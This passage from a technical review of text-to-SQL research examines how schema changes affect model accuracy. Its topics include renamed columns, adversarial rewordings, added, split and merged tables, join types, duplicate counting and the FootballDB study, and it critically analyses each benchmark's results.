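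More natural names correlated moderately with better schema linking and higher execution accuracy. The questions and queries were unpublished, so memorised answers cannot explain the difference. Luoma and Kumar suggest placing a view with readable names over a database with cryptic names. A view is a stored query that behaves like a table, so the model can use the readable names while existing software keeps using the old ones.

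A human analyst unfamiliar with `DfltSlp` would also do worse than one who sees a full English name, so a model's failure on such a column is not evidence of a shortcut.

### Searching for damaging descriptions

A schema in the prompt often includes a description and some sample values for each column, which can also be reworded. Wang, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Rules*, built a system called SAGE that automatically searches for rewordings that make a model fail. For each question that the tested model answers correctly, a language model proposes three possible weaknesses, consults stored failures from earlier searches, and rewrites either the question or the information about three to five columns. The table and column names do not change. A checker, also a language model, rejects rewordings that would alter the correct answer. The search on each proposed weakness stops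 when the tested model fails, or after three rounds.

On BIRD, SAGE found a damaging rewording for 84.45% of the 823 questions that Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter open model from Google, had answered correctly. Rewording only one part of the input gave these results:

| Part reworded | Questions with a failure |
|---|---|
| Question and its hint | 73.75% |
| Information about columns the answer needs | 51.15% |
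| Information about other columns | 48.12% |

Changing columns that the answer doesn't need hurt performance almost as much as changing columns that it does need. If the model failed mainly because it could no longer identify the right column, the difference should be larger. The new text may have made other columns look relevant, or the model may be sensitive to almost any change in a long prompt.

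Chance probably explains some of the failures as well. The system tries several rewordings of each question and counts a failure if any one of them makes the model answer wrongly. It also ran the models with their default settings, which usually include some randomness, so a model that answers correctly nine times in ten would eventually fail even if the prompt never changed. Wang and colleagues report no control that repeats the original prompt as many times, so their results don't show how many of the failures the rewording caused. The failure rate rose with each round of search, from 54.07% after one round to 72.54% after two and 84.45% after three.

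Invalid rewordings are a smaller problem. In a sample of 100, the checker agreed with the majority of three human judges in 89.3% of cases. GPT-5.1 reviewed 2,000 rewordings that the checker had accepted and agreed with it on 95.62% of those about irrelevant columns, but only 87.44% of those about needed columns. Rewordings that change the meaning are more likely to make a model fail, so they may be more common among the counted failures than in these samples.

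A single round that reused the weaknesses found in Gemma 3 cut GPT-4o's accuracy on BIRD from 65.38% to 22.36%. The search could reword the question as well as the column information, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the schema descriptions. These numbers are a worst case found by search, so they aren't comparable with the losses on Spider-Syn or Dr.Spider, where each change was fixed before testing.

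### Word overlap and meaning

A drop after renaming can combine two effects. The question and the schema may no longer share a word, or the new name may no longer tell a reader what the column holds. Only the first is a sign of a shortcut. The designs differ in which of these they remove, and in whether a query with the old names would still run:

| Change | Shared word with the question | Meaning clear from the name | Old names still work |
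|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the question | Removed | Yes | Yes |
| Synonym in the schema | Removed | Yes, if the synonym is good | No |
| Readable abbreviation | Partly kept | Mostly | No |
| Cryptic abbreviation | Removed | No | No |
| Random code with a lookup tool | Removed from the schema | Only through the tool | No |

Replacing words with synonyms is the cleanest test of reliance on word overlap between question and schema, because it preserves most of the meaning. Dr.Spider does this separately for questions and schemas, which also helps check whether models write memorised names, since only renaming the schema makes the old names wrong. Codex's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 54.7% when the question used synonyms for columns, and from 68.9% to 62.0% when the schema did. If Codex had mainly been writing remembered names, the second fall should have been larger than the first. For T5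 with PICARD the falls were closer, at 13.8 points for the question and 16.5 for the schema. The comparison is imperfect because a language model rephrased the questions and sometimes changed more than the column words.

Readable abbreviations keep some of the overlap with the question's wording, since `rank-pts` still contains "rank", which may be why they did less harm than synonyms. Cryptic abbreviations remove both overlap and meaning. The three levels in *SNAILS* can partly separate the effects of losing each. Going from `Regular` to `Low` mostly removes matching words, while going from `Low` to `Least` also removes meaning. An average correlation across all three levels mixes the two effects.

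Random codes carry no meaning, so the test has to supply it some other way. Khoeurn and colleagues used their catalogue of business terms. When Gemini 3.1 Pro could look up the column behind each term, it did almost as well with coded names as with real ones, so it could evidently copy meaningless names without trouble. It may still have relied on word overlap, because the business terms may share words with the question.

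None of these benchmarks swaps the names of two existing columns. The classification in *SNAILS* excludes this case by assuming that a name describes its contents. If the hospital called its albumin column `WBC` and its white blood cell column `ALB`, and the column descriptions in the prompt explained this, a model that relies on the names would still write `ALB < 3.5`. That query would run, but it would compare white cell counts with 3.5 and return no patients. A model that follows the descriptions would write `WBC < 3.5` and find patients 1 and 3. People would make mistakes on such a schema too, so the test would need human scores for comparison before anyone could attribute a model's errors to a shortcut.

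## Adding, splitting and merging tables

Renaming keeps the same tables and the same links between them. If a hospital adds an appointments table or splits its laboratory results across three tables, a model must also work out again which tables the query needs. Zhang and colleagues tested such changes in EvoSchema and found that some models joined every table in the prompt.

Suppose the new `appointment` table has rows for patients 1 and 2 but none for patient 3. The question about low albumin still needs only `patient` and `laboratory`, but a model with this habit writes:

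```sql
SELECT DISTINCT p.ID, p.SEX, p.Diagnosis
FROM patient AS p
JOIN laboratory AS lab ON lab.ID = p.ID
JOIN appointment AS a ON a.ID = p.ID
WHERE lab.ALB < 3.5;
```

The extra join removes patient 3, so the query returns only patient 1. If patient 3 also had an appointment, the query would still pass on execution accuracy, because DISTINCT removes the repeated rows.

### Ten changes to BIRD

EvoSchema pairs each BIRD question with its reference query and the CREATE TABLE statements for the tables that the query uses. BIRD's databases average 7.3 tables, so the prompt usually shows only a small part of the database. Zhang and colleagues kept the questions fixed and changed the schemas in ten ways:

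| Change | How the team made it | Reference query |
|---|---|---|
| Add columns | GPT-3.5 proposes plausible columns and a program inserts them at random positions | Unchanged |
| Remove columns | A program deletes columns that the query doesn't use | Unchanged |
| Rename columns | GPT-3.5 proposes similar names | Gets the new names |
| Split columns | People divide a name, address or date into parts | People rewrite it |
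| Merge columns | People combine such parts into one column | People rewrite it |
| Add tables | A program adds one to three other tables from the same database | Unchanged |
| Remove tables | A program deletes a table that the query uses | None, since the model should refuse |
| Rename tables | GPT-3.5 proposes similar names | Gets the new names |
| Split tables | GPT-4 divides a table into smaller ones and copies the primary key into each | GPT-4 rewrites it |
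| Merge tables | GPT-4 combines two tables into one | GPT-4 rewrites it |

Splitting and merging tables were the riskiest changes, because GPT-4 had to change the tables, keys and query consistently. Five annotators with SQL expertise spent an estimated 175 hours checking about 1,500 split and 1,100 merged test examples. The team estimates that about 30% of the split and merged tables the language models produced were of low quality, so results from an unchecked version of this test would be hard to trust.

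The check may not have removed every problem. In the paper's example, the table that merges `patient` and `laboratory` has ID as its declared primary key, which allows only one row per patient. If patients can have several laboratory tests, the declaration is false, and a model that relies on it could reasonably leave out DISTINCT. If the test database has one row per patient, it can't reveal the miscounts that merging normally causes.

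Measuring execution accuracy requires data as well as a schema, so the team made up values to fill the changed databases and dropped the questions whose reference query would not run on them. Some of the remaining reference queries return nothing, and a wrong query that also returns nothing counts as correct.

### Measuring the choice of tables

EvoSchema also scores the tables in a query directly. Precision *P* is the share of the model's tables that the reference query uses, and recall *R* is the share of the reference query's tables that the model uses. Table match combines them:

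$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The query with the unnecessary `appointment` join uses three tables, two of them correct, so its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1. Its table match is 0.8, whether or not the extra join changes the result. Column match is calculated the same way, using columns instead of tables.

### Results for models trained on unchanged schemas

The team fine-tuned four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on BIRD's original training examples but did not fine-tune GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The table shows execution accuracy in percent.

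| Schema | Test questions | Code Llama | Mistral | Llama 3 | SQLCoder | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,068 | 58 | 59 | 55 | 58 | 44 | 47 |
| Columns added | 846 | 57 | 56 | 52 | 55 | 43 | 46 |
| Columns removed | 1,076 | 59 | 60 | 56 | 60 | 45 | 47 |
| Columns renamed | 947 | 54 | 55 | 49 | 56 | 43 | 45 |
| Columns split | 37 | 41 | 35 | 38 | 43 | 41 | 46 |
| Columns merged | 44 | 70 | 70 | 73 | 66 | 61 | 68 |
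| Tables added | 1,014 | 40 | 39 | 37 | 40 | 44 | 48 |
| Tables renamed | 1,063 | 56 | 55 | 52 | 56 | 43 | 47 |
| Tables split | 824 | 38 | 36 | 40 | 43 | 40 | 47 |
| Tables merged | 569 | 43 | 45 | 42 | 47 | 37 | 45 |

Adding tables lowered the fine-tuned models' accuracy by 18 to 20 points, although the original reference query was still correct. GPT-4's accuracy rose by one point. Splitting tables lowered the fine-tuned models' accuracy by 15 to 23 points but did not lower GPT-4's. Renaming tables lowered accuracy by at most four points for any model, and renaming columns by at most six.

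The match scores, also in percent, show where Code Llama and GPT-4 differ:

| Schema | Table match, Code Llama | Table match, GPT-4 | Column match, Code Llama | Column match, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.77 | 88.98 | 80.66 | 80.78 |
| Columns renamed | 85.28 | 83.20 | 76.50 | 75.90 |
| Tables renamed | 88.84 | 88.45 | 79.60 | 80.04 |
| Tables added | 57.88 | 85.79 | 63.81 | 79.32 |
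| Tables split | 71.99 | 80.68 | 75.30 | 77.41 |
| Tables merged | 85.29 | 86.99 | 65.56 | 68.13 |

Code Llama and GPT-4 choose tables about equally well on the original schemas. Adding irrelevant tables lowers Code Llama's table match by 32 points and GPT-4's by 3. After a merge, both models mostly find the merged table, but their column match falls by 13 to 15 points. GPT-4 had no training on BIRD's prompts, so this loss probably comes from something other than a training habit, such as having to choose among more columns in one table.

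### What the rows can and can't be compared on

The rows of the execution table cover different questions, which explains some of the differences between their scores. On the 44 questions with merged columns, every model scored higher than on the originals, GPT-4 by 21 points. Merging a first and last name is unlikely to help that much, so these questions were probably easier even before the columns were merged.

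The row for split columns covers 37 questions, so each answer changes a model's score by 2.7 percentage points. The best model in that row, GPT-4 (46%), answered four more questions correctly than the worst, Mistral (35%).

The bias is in the opposite direction for merged tables. Questions that use only one table have nothing to merge, so this row leaves out BIRD's simplest questions. Code Llama's fall from 58% to 43% therefore overstates the harm from merging. GPT-4 may even have improved despite its two-point fall, since its score on the same questions before merging may have been below 45%. Comparing each model's scores on the same questions before and after merging would show the actual effect.

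GPT-4 also starts 11 points below Code Llama, so it has less accuracy to lose. Part of that gap seems to come from the scoring. Code Llama had learned BIRD's conventions, such as which columns an answer should return, from thousands of examples, and following them raises execution accuracy. When people judged samples of 200 questions instead, GPT-4 scored 62% on the original schemas and Code Llama 65%. By the same judgements, adding tables lowered GPT-4's score by 6 points and Code Llama's by 19. With samples this small, GPT-4's loss could easily be chance, but Code Llama's could not.

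GPT-4 designed the split and merged tables and wrote the first version of their reference queries, so these tables may have been easier for GPT-4 than for other models. Such an advantage can't explain the result for added tables, which came unaltered from BIRD's databases.

### The habit of joining every table

Zhang and colleagues read the incorrect queries and found that the fine-tuned models tended to join all the tables in the prompt, relevant or not. They attribute this to the training prompts, which contained only the tables each answer needed, so joining all of them was never wrong.

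The table match scores suggest that the four fine-tuned models joined every table in the prompt on nearly every question. If the prompt contains two irrelevant tables, a model that always does this has a table match of 50% on a question that needs one table and 67% on a question that needs two. About three-quarters of the questions need at least two tables, judging by the 1,139 of 1,534 for which the team could merge tables, so such a model would average about 63%. The fine-tuned models scored between 55% and 58%, which is about what one would expect given that they also made some mistakes with tables on the original schemas. The estimate is rough, since the number of added tables varied from one to three. Execution accuracy fell by less, probably because many of the extra joins left the result unchanged.

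To test the explanation, the team trained Code Llama again on the same questions and queries, this time with irrelevant tables in the prompts:

| Test schema | Table match, needed tables only in training | Table match, irrelevant tables in training | Column match, needed tables only | Column match, irrelevant tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.77 | 87.65 | 80.66 | 79.24 |
| Columns added | 89.73 | 86.35 | 78.26 | 75.31 |
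| Columns renamed | 85.28 | 81.90 | 76.50 | 73.28 |
| Tables renamed | 88.84 | 86.84 | 79.60 | 78.47 |
| Tables added | 57.88 | 88.01 | 63.81 | 79.51 |
| Tables split | 71.99 | 67.27 | 75.30 | 70.39 |
| Tables merged | 85.29 | 83.56 | 65.56 | 63.59 |

Table match on the added-tables test rose by 30 points, to slightly above the same model's score on the original schemas. Only the training prompts had changed, so this is strong evidence that their format caused the habit. It also shows that one to three extra tables do not make the task much harder for a model trained with them.

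On every other test the new model did slightly worse, and on split tables it lost almost five points, possibly because it had learned an easy way to recognise an irrelevant table. An added table usually concerns a different subject from the question, such as appointments when the question is about albumin. But when the laboratory results are split into three tables, all three concern laboratory tests, and only the column names show which one has the albumin levels. The team also limited training prompts to 1,024 tokens, so some of the longer prompts may have lost part of the schema. The experiment used one model and the paper gives only match scores for it, so losses of two or three points are weak evidence. The team concludes that a robust model needs training on all the kinds of change.

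The same paper supports the diagnosis with a test that required no retraining. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, first removed the tables and columns it judged irrelevant, which made the prompt look like the fine-tuned Code Llama's training data again. Code Llama then wrote the query from what was left. On the human-judged sample with added tables, this raised Code Llama's accuracy from 46% to 57%.

### A training habit or a remembered database?

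Models remembering BIRD can't explain the losses on added tables, because a remembered reference query would still have been correct after tables were added. Renaming should also hurt a model that writes remembered names, but the fine-tuned models lost little from it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model avoids joining unneeded tables when it has trained on the same database. They split BIRD's training data so that every test database also appeared in training, and fine-tuned Code Llama on the training part with unchanged schemas. Its table match was 87.24% on the original schemas and 61.13% with added tables. The model still joined tables that questions did not need, even though its training queries had shown what the databases' tables were for.

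The parsers in Li and colleagues' restructuring test paid too little attention to the schema, whereas these models followed it too closely. They copied the names correctly and often found the links between tables, but the number of joins they wrote depended on the length of the table list.

GPT-4's result on added tables is weak evidence on whether it memorised BIRD. If it had, adding tables from the same database would only have made the prompt look more like the original. Its steady score on split tables is stronger evidence, because the old reference queries no longer work there and GPT-4 must have used the new schema to write many of its queries.

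EvoSchema's original prompts also make the task easier than text-to-SQL usually is, because they list only the needed tables, whereas someone querying a real database has to find them. A fall in score after the team adds tables therefore partly measures the loss of that hint. GPT-4's score fell little without the hint, so the hint was probably worth only a few points to a model without the habit.

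### The same training format in other systems

Many systems have used this training format because they first select the relevant part of the schema and then pass it to a second model that writes the query. Researchers often train the second model on perfect selections. Glass, Eyceoz and colleagues (2025) warned in *Extractive Schema Linking for Text-to-SQL* that this leaves the model unprepared for the selector's mistakes, so they added randomly chosen irrelevant items to the training prompts.

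In *JOLT-SQL*, Song, Zan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter open model from Alibaba. During training, the model could use either the full schema or only the needed parts when writing the query. At test time it received the full schema, the needed parts, or its own imperfect selection. The table gives execution accuracy in percent.

| Schema in training | Schema in testing | Spider | BIRD |
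|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 82.8 | 52.9 |
| Full | Needed parts | 89.6 | 68.5 |
| Needed parts | Needed parts | 90.5 | 72.2 |
| Full | Imperfect selection | 85.9 | 59.2 |
| Needed parts | Imperfect selection | 86.1 | 58.6 |

Training on only the needed parts of the schema raised the BIRD score by almost four points when the test prompts also contained only those parts. The advantage disappeared when the parts were selected imperfectly. Adding random irrelevant columns in training raised the score with imperfect selections from 58.6% to 59.6%, and adding columns that the model tended to confuse with the needed ones raised it to 60.4%.

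These differences are much smaller than Code Llama's 18-point loss in EvoSchema. The imperfect selections were mostly correct (about three in four of their columns on BIRD were needed), so the habit could do less harm. They also missed about 5% of the needed columns, and no training format can make up for columns missing from the prompt.

The first two rows suggest that a small model can lose accuracy on a long schema without having learned any shortcut. A model trained on full schemas still scored almost 16 points lower on BIRD with the full schema than with only the needed parts. Some of that gap comes from the hint that the shorter schema gives about which parts to use, and the rest comes from the difficulty of finding the right columns among many.

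### Newer models with full schemas

Irrelevant columns affect stronger models less than weaker ones. Maamari, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *The Death of Schema Linking?*, gave twelve models every column that a BIRD question needed and then added irrelevant columns, up to 99% of the total. The best and worst models were about 14 points apart with no irrelevant columns and about 28 points apart at 99%. The irrelevant columns were chosen at random, some from other databases, so they were probably easier to ignore than a second table about the same subject.

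Selecting columns first did more harm than good for the strongest of these models, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro. The strictest selection method in the study kept every needed column for only 77% of the questions.

Later studies still find a benefit from shorter schemas on BIRD. *Rethinking Schema Linking* (2025) reports gains of 5.41% and 5.77% from using a selected schema instead of the full one. In *NL2SQLBench*, Hou, Pei and colleagues (2026) ran four systems on the open model DeepSeek-V3 and replaced each system's schema selection with exactly the parts needed. TA-SQL gained the most, rising from 59.71% to 69.10%. That gain is an upper limit on the benefit of removing irrelevant tables, because the perfect selection also supplies anything the system had missed and shows which tables to use.

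Newer models can still add needless joins. *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design* (Zhang, Miao and Wang, 2026) gives an example from BIRD's chemistry database, "What atoms are connected in single type bonds?" The answer needs only the tables `bond` and `connected`, but a model that sees the whole schema may also join `atom` twice. The paper proposes showing the model only a relevant group of tables, which, combined with clearer names and ready-made joins, raised execution accuracy by up to 4.2%. One example doesn't show how often newer models add needless joins, and measuring that would require a score like table match.

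Current models don't join every table they see. McMillan (2026), in *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, put all 24 tables of a business database in the prompt and asked questions that needed from one table to five or more. GPT-5.2 answered 82.0% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 81.4%. The lowest score among the ten models tested this way was 62.6%, for Llama 4 Scout. No model could have scored that well by joining all 24 tables each time. But the database comes from TPC-DS, a long-used public benchmark, so the models may have known its tables before reading the prompt. McMillan didn't test a prompt with only the needed tables, so the effect of the extra tables on accuracy is unknown.

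McMillan also let Claude models search the schema in files instead of reading it all in the prompt. The models found the right tables almost every time in schemas of up to 1,000 tables. The test had only 20 questions for each schema size and scored the choice of tables, not the SQL.

In very large databases, text-to-SQL systems usually fail by missing tables that the answer needs. *AutoLink* (2025) compares methods for selecting the relevant parts of the schema on Spider 2.0-Lite. On databases with more than 3,000 columns, the older methods found everything a query needed less than 40% of the time, while the paper's own method, which starts with a small part of the schema and looks up more as it goes, did so about 90% of the time. The older methods' execution accuracy also fell as the schemas grew.

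The largest databases in Spider 2.0-Snow have descriptions of about 2.6 million tokens, too long for most models to read at once. Liu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Database Context Compression for Text-to-SQL on Real-World Large Databases*, found that selecting from these raw descriptions never recovered all the needed items. Much of the length was repetition, such as long series of tables with the same columns for different dates or regions. Stating each repeated part only once shortened the descriptions to about 35,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 then found everything needed for 56.5% of the questions, and Claude Opus 4.7 for 63.1%. The shorter descriptions raised the final accuracy of three complete systems by less than two points each.

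## Denormalised schemas and queries with fewer joins

When a merge removes a join, the correct query gets shorter, so a drop in accuracy afterwards is hard to blame on longer or more complex SQL. A gain after a merge is weaker evidence, because it may only show that joins are hard. In *Falcon* (2025), a Chinese benchmark for business databases, the error rate reached 78.57% on queries over four or more tables, but those queries answer different questions from the ones over fewer tables, and the questions are probably harder in other ways too. In *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025), a text-to-SQL method did better on the multi-table sets (82.3%) than on the single-table ones (71.5%). Measuring the effect of joins requires testing the same question on schemas that need different numbers of joins.

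Li and colleagues' restructuring test and EvoSchema both include merges that reduce the number of joins, but merging is only one of several changes in each. Kohita's study of normal forms varies the number of joins throughout.

### One, two or three tables

Kohita tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released in 2024 and early 2025. The simplest setting has three kinds of record, A, B and C. Each A belongs to a B and each B to a C, as classes belong to departments and departments to divisions. The schema therefore needs one table in first normal form, two in second and three in third. The values are integers, and the questions are already close to SQL, such as "List records where a ≥ 3".

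The six question types differ in which of A, B and C must be present in a returned row. With three generated datasets and five filter values per type, each schema gets 90 questions. All eight models answered every question correctly on the single table. The table below gives their execution accuracy (%) on the other two schemas, first with no examples in the prompt and then with five example questions and their queries.

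| Model | Two tables | Three tables | Two tables, five examples | Three tables, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38 | 21 | 64 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 38 | 21 | 92 | 91 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51 | 26 | 81 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38 | 21 | 82 | 89 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38 | 21 | 93 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38 | 21 | 81 | 94 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 21 | 94 | 92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46 | 22 | 86 | 92 |

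Without examples, five of the eight models have identical scores on both schemas. These models differ a lot in strength, so they probably all made the same mistake rather than independent ones.

### Ordinary joins and left joins

Suppose the hospital admits patient 4, who has lupus and has had no laboratory tests. Someone asks for the patients with lupus and their albumin levels, and a model writes:

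```sql
SELECT p.ID, lab.ALB
FROM patient AS p
JOIN laboratory AS lab ON lab.ID = p.ID
WHERE p.Diagnosis = 'lupus';
```

This query returns patient 1's two results and leaves out patient 4, because an ordinary join keeps only rows that have a match in the other table. Replacing `JOIN` with `LEFT JOIN` keeps every row of the first table, so patient 4 appears with an empty albumin cell. If the hospital had merged the two tables and kept a row for patient 4, a plain `SELECT` would return that patient without the model having to choose a join type.

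Kohita's reference queries keep unmatched rows wherever a question type allows part of the row to be empty. An inner join gives the right answer for only two of the six question types with two tables, and for only one with three tables. A model that found the right tables and columns but always used an inner join would score at least 33% with two tables and 17% with three. The five models scored 38% and 21%, which is four more correct answers out of 90 each time. The extra correct answers probably came from questions where every row happened to have a match.

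Kohita's reading of the errors is consistent with this. The models often wrote an ordinary join where the reference query had a left join. They also tended to start from table A when the question was about B or C. A left join keeps the unmatched rows only of the table it starts from, so a query that uses one to list departments with no classes has to start from the departments.

This is arguably a failure to read the schema. "List records where a ≥ 3" asks for all such records, and an ordinary join loses some of them. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for AI agents that prepare data, counts an ordinary join that drops valid rows as the agent's error, separate from errors caused by an ambiguous task. *Bridging Global Intent with Local Details* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a model's ordinary join left out schools with no test scores and the corrected query used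 a left join.

But the schema often isn't enough to decide this, because CREATE TABLE statements can leave open whether some rows have no match. A question about departments also doesn't usually specify whether to list a department with no classes. *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* (2026) attributes many apparent text-to-SQL errors to this kind of ambiguity, for instance when the reference query assumes a constraint that the question leaves out.

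The preference for ordinary joins may also come from the training data. *MCS-SQL* (2024) notes that BIRD's queries include LEFT JOIN and Spider's do not, so a model trained on Spider-style queries would have had little reason to use LEFT JOIN and may have learned the ordinary join as part of a template.

Five example questions with their queries raised GPT-4o's score from 38% to 92% on two tables and from 21% to 91% on three. This suggests that most of the errors came from an unstated convention, that the user wants unmatched rows kept. Five examples can easily show a model that convention, but they are unlikely to teach it how to read a schema.

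The gain does not prove that the models read the schema well, either. The test has only six types of question, so five examples may cover most of the query forms it requires, and a model could copy a form and change the filter. A better test would state the convention in one sentence of the prompt and give no examples, but Kohita reports no such run. Even with examples, GPT-4o mini reached only 64% and 59%, so the smaller model had some difficulty beyond the convention.

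### More realistic synthetic data

Kohita then generated data about flights, library loans and class registrations, with meaningful names and questions closer to what a user would ask. GPT-4o scored 99% on one table, 71% on two and 65% on three. With five examples, it scored 100%, 95% and 94%. The other models followed the same pattern, and with examples all except GPT-4o mini reached at least 93% on three tables.

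The models probably did better here than on the plain integers partly because the names helped. Kohita thinks it mattered more that few values were missing. Where every row has a match, an ordinary join and a left join return the same result, so the wrong choice goes unnoticed. The measured drop in performance from normalisation in these tests therefore depends on how many unmatched rows the generator happened to produce.

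Some of the new errors were real mistakes in schema linking that no convention explains. In the library data, models took a book's due date from the table of books instead of the table of loans. In the class data, they confused the professor who advises a student with the one who teaches the class. A merged table can reduce these errors by giving each role its own column.

### Counting papers in a merged table

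The results reversed on real data. Kohita took papers that mention "large language model" from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, with their authors and the papers they cite, and stored them under three schemas. The most normalised schema gives every kind of record and every relationship its own table. The middle schema stores details that occur once per record, such as an author's citation statistics, in that record's table. The most merged schema copies further details into the main tables to reduce joins, but keeps papers and authors in separate tables.

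Eight models answered questions from 26 templates that look up records and 29 that count or otherwise aggregate them. The table shows execution accuracy in percent for four of the models.

| Model | Examples | Most merged | Middle | Most normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 39 | 74 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | Five | 52 | 76 | 77 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 61 | 79 | 79 |
| GPT-4.1 | Five | 68 | 80 | 81 |
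| Gemini 1.5 Pro | None | 20 | 60 | 55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Five | 35 | 70 | 64 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 55 | 81 | 79 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Five | 66 | 81 | 81 |

Every model did worst on the most merged schema. For lookups the average gap was 13 points, and for aggregation it was 30. The main cause was repeated rows, which a small invented table can illustrate:

| paper_id | category | citations | author |
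|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Language | 10 | Ito |
| 1 | Language | 10 | Park |
| 2 | Language | 40 | Ito |
| 2 | Language | 40 | Silva |
| 3 | Vision | 10 | Park |

The table has one row for each author of each paper, so for the question "How many papers are there?", `COUNT(*)` returns 5 and `COUNT(DISTINCT paper_id)` returns the correct 3. The count of women in the merged hospital table has the same problem.

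Adding DISTINCT does not repair every query. The three papers have 60 citations in total. `SUM(citations)` returns 110, because it adds papers 1 and 2 twice. `SUM(DISTINCT citations)` returns 50, because papers 1 and 3 both have 10 citations and it counts that value once. The query has to reduce the table to one row per paper before adding:

```sql
SELECT SUM(citations)
FROM (SELECT DISTINCT paper_id, citations FROM paper_author) AS papers;
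```

A merged table is in effect a precomputed join, and joins multiply rows in a normalised schema too. *Aggregation Consistency Errors in Semantic Layers and How to Avoid Them* (2023) calls this join fanout. In its example, a table has one man and one woman, but after a join with two other tables the woman has six times as many rows. Normalised schemas avoid the problem only for questions that need no such join, such as "How many papers are there?", which a table with one row per paper answers directly.

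As this example would lead us to expect, Kohita's models wrongly left out `DISTINCT` when listing papers and used `COUNT(*)` when counting them by category. The duplicates in the category count were in a table called `papers`, and that name made the wrong count more likely. A careful reader would have noticed the problem from a declared primary key, if the prompt included one.

A model would make the counting error if it filled in the usual template for "how many" questions, but also if it used the schema without identifying what one row represents. *Same Data, Different Schemas* also reports overcounting in tables that merge several kinds of record, where models omit the filter that separates the kinds.

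Part of the gap may again come from a convention. For a count of papers by affiliation and publication type, the reference query on the merged schema has to exclude rows where either value is missing, and the models often left that filter out. It is unclear from the question whether papers with no known affiliation should form their own group. Kohita attributes the advantage of the normalised schemas partly to the way their design handles missing values. For example, if a schema stores affiliations in a linking table, a paper with no affiliation has no row there, so an ordinary join drops it.

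So the reference queries kept incomplete rows in the synthetic tests and dropped them in at least some of the real ones. In each case, scores were higher on the schema where the simplest query handled these rows as the reference query did. This is a reason to be careful with general claims that models do better on merged or normalised schemas.

The five examples helped less on the real data than on the synthetic data, adding about 8 points on the most merged schema and 2 or 3 on the others. The real data had 55 varied templates, so five examples could not cover most of the query forms, as they may have done with the synthetic data's six templates. Performance on aggregation queries on the merged schema kept improving as Kohita added more examples, probably because each one taught the model another rule about duplicates.

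These results are not evidence that the models had memorised databases, since the synthetic data was new and the questions about papers were written for the study. All eight models scored 100% in the single-table setting, which is weak evidence against a habit of adding joins, since no model was marked wrong for adding one. However, the questions in that setting were very easy, so a habit that appears only with realistic questions could have gone undetected.

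### Football questions under three schemas

For an earlier study, *Evaluating the Data Model Robustness of Text-to-SQL Systems*, Fürst, Kosten and colleagues (2024) ran a public question-answering website about football's World Cup for nine months around the 2022 tournament. Several hundred people asked roughly 6,000 questions. The team chose 400 of these, 300 for training and 100 for testing, and wrote a reference query for each question under each of three schemas. They call the resulting dataset FootballDB.

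The first schema has a table of matches with one foreign key for the home team and another for the away team. Users rarely said which team was at home, so a query for "What was the score between Germany and Brazil in 2014?" has to allow for both arrangements, which makes it long. The second schema replaces the two foreign keys with two linking tables. The third has a row for each team in each match, with columns for the team and its opponent, so a query can look for Germany as the team and Brazil as the opponent.

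| | First schema | Second schema | Third schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 13 | 16 | 15 |
| Joins per test query | 1.78 | 2.63 | 1.45 |
| UNIONs and similar operations per test query | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Characters per test query | 232 | 282 | 193 |

The third schema has more tables than the first but needs fewer joins, because the team designed it around the questions people asked. It also stores each match twice in one table, so a model that counted that table's rows would get twice the actual number of matches.

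The team tested five systems. ValueNet is a small parser that first writes queries in a simplified format. Two systems combine T5 with PICARD, which filters out invalid SQL, and one of them also receives the primary and foreign keys. The other two, GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, were given examples in the prompt instead of being trained on them. The table shows execution accuracy in percent.

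| System | Training questions or examples | First schema | Second schema | Third schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueNet | 100 | 16 | 14 | 21 |
| ValueNet | 300 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| T5 with PICARD | 300 | 29 | 32 | 29 |
| T5 with PICARD and keys | 100 | 27 | 29 | 25 |
| T5 with PICARD and keys | 300 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10 | 41 | 37 | 38.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 30 | 37 | 37.5 | 37 |
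| Llama 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 2 | 8 | 16 | 14.5 | 15 |

Fürst and colleagues conclude that the choice of schema matters for small and medium-sized models and that large models are robust to it. The evidence that it matters for the smaller models is weak. With 100 test questions, the gains on the third schema amount to three to five questions, and T5 with keys did worst on that schema when it had only 100 training questions. ValueNet did better on the third schema at every training size, but its simplified format can't express some of the queries that the other two schemas need, which is a limit of the software and has little to do with how the model reads a schema.

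Listing the keys in the input had a larger effect, raising T5's accuracy by 9, 6 and 12 points on the three schemas with 300 training questions. This is some evidence that T5 used the keys to connect the tables, because a model that took the whole query from the wording of the question would have gained nothing from them.

The amount of training data also mattered more than the schema. Increasing the training set from 100 to 300 questions raised the score of T5 with keys by 9 to 16 points. Further data helped less, at least for ValueNet, whose score on the third schema rose only from 25% to 29% when the team trained it on 895 questions.

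The team acknowledges that users' questions shaped the second and third schemas, so the test somewhat favours those schemas. The team also sampled the 400 questions based on how hard their queries were under the third schema, and used only one database.

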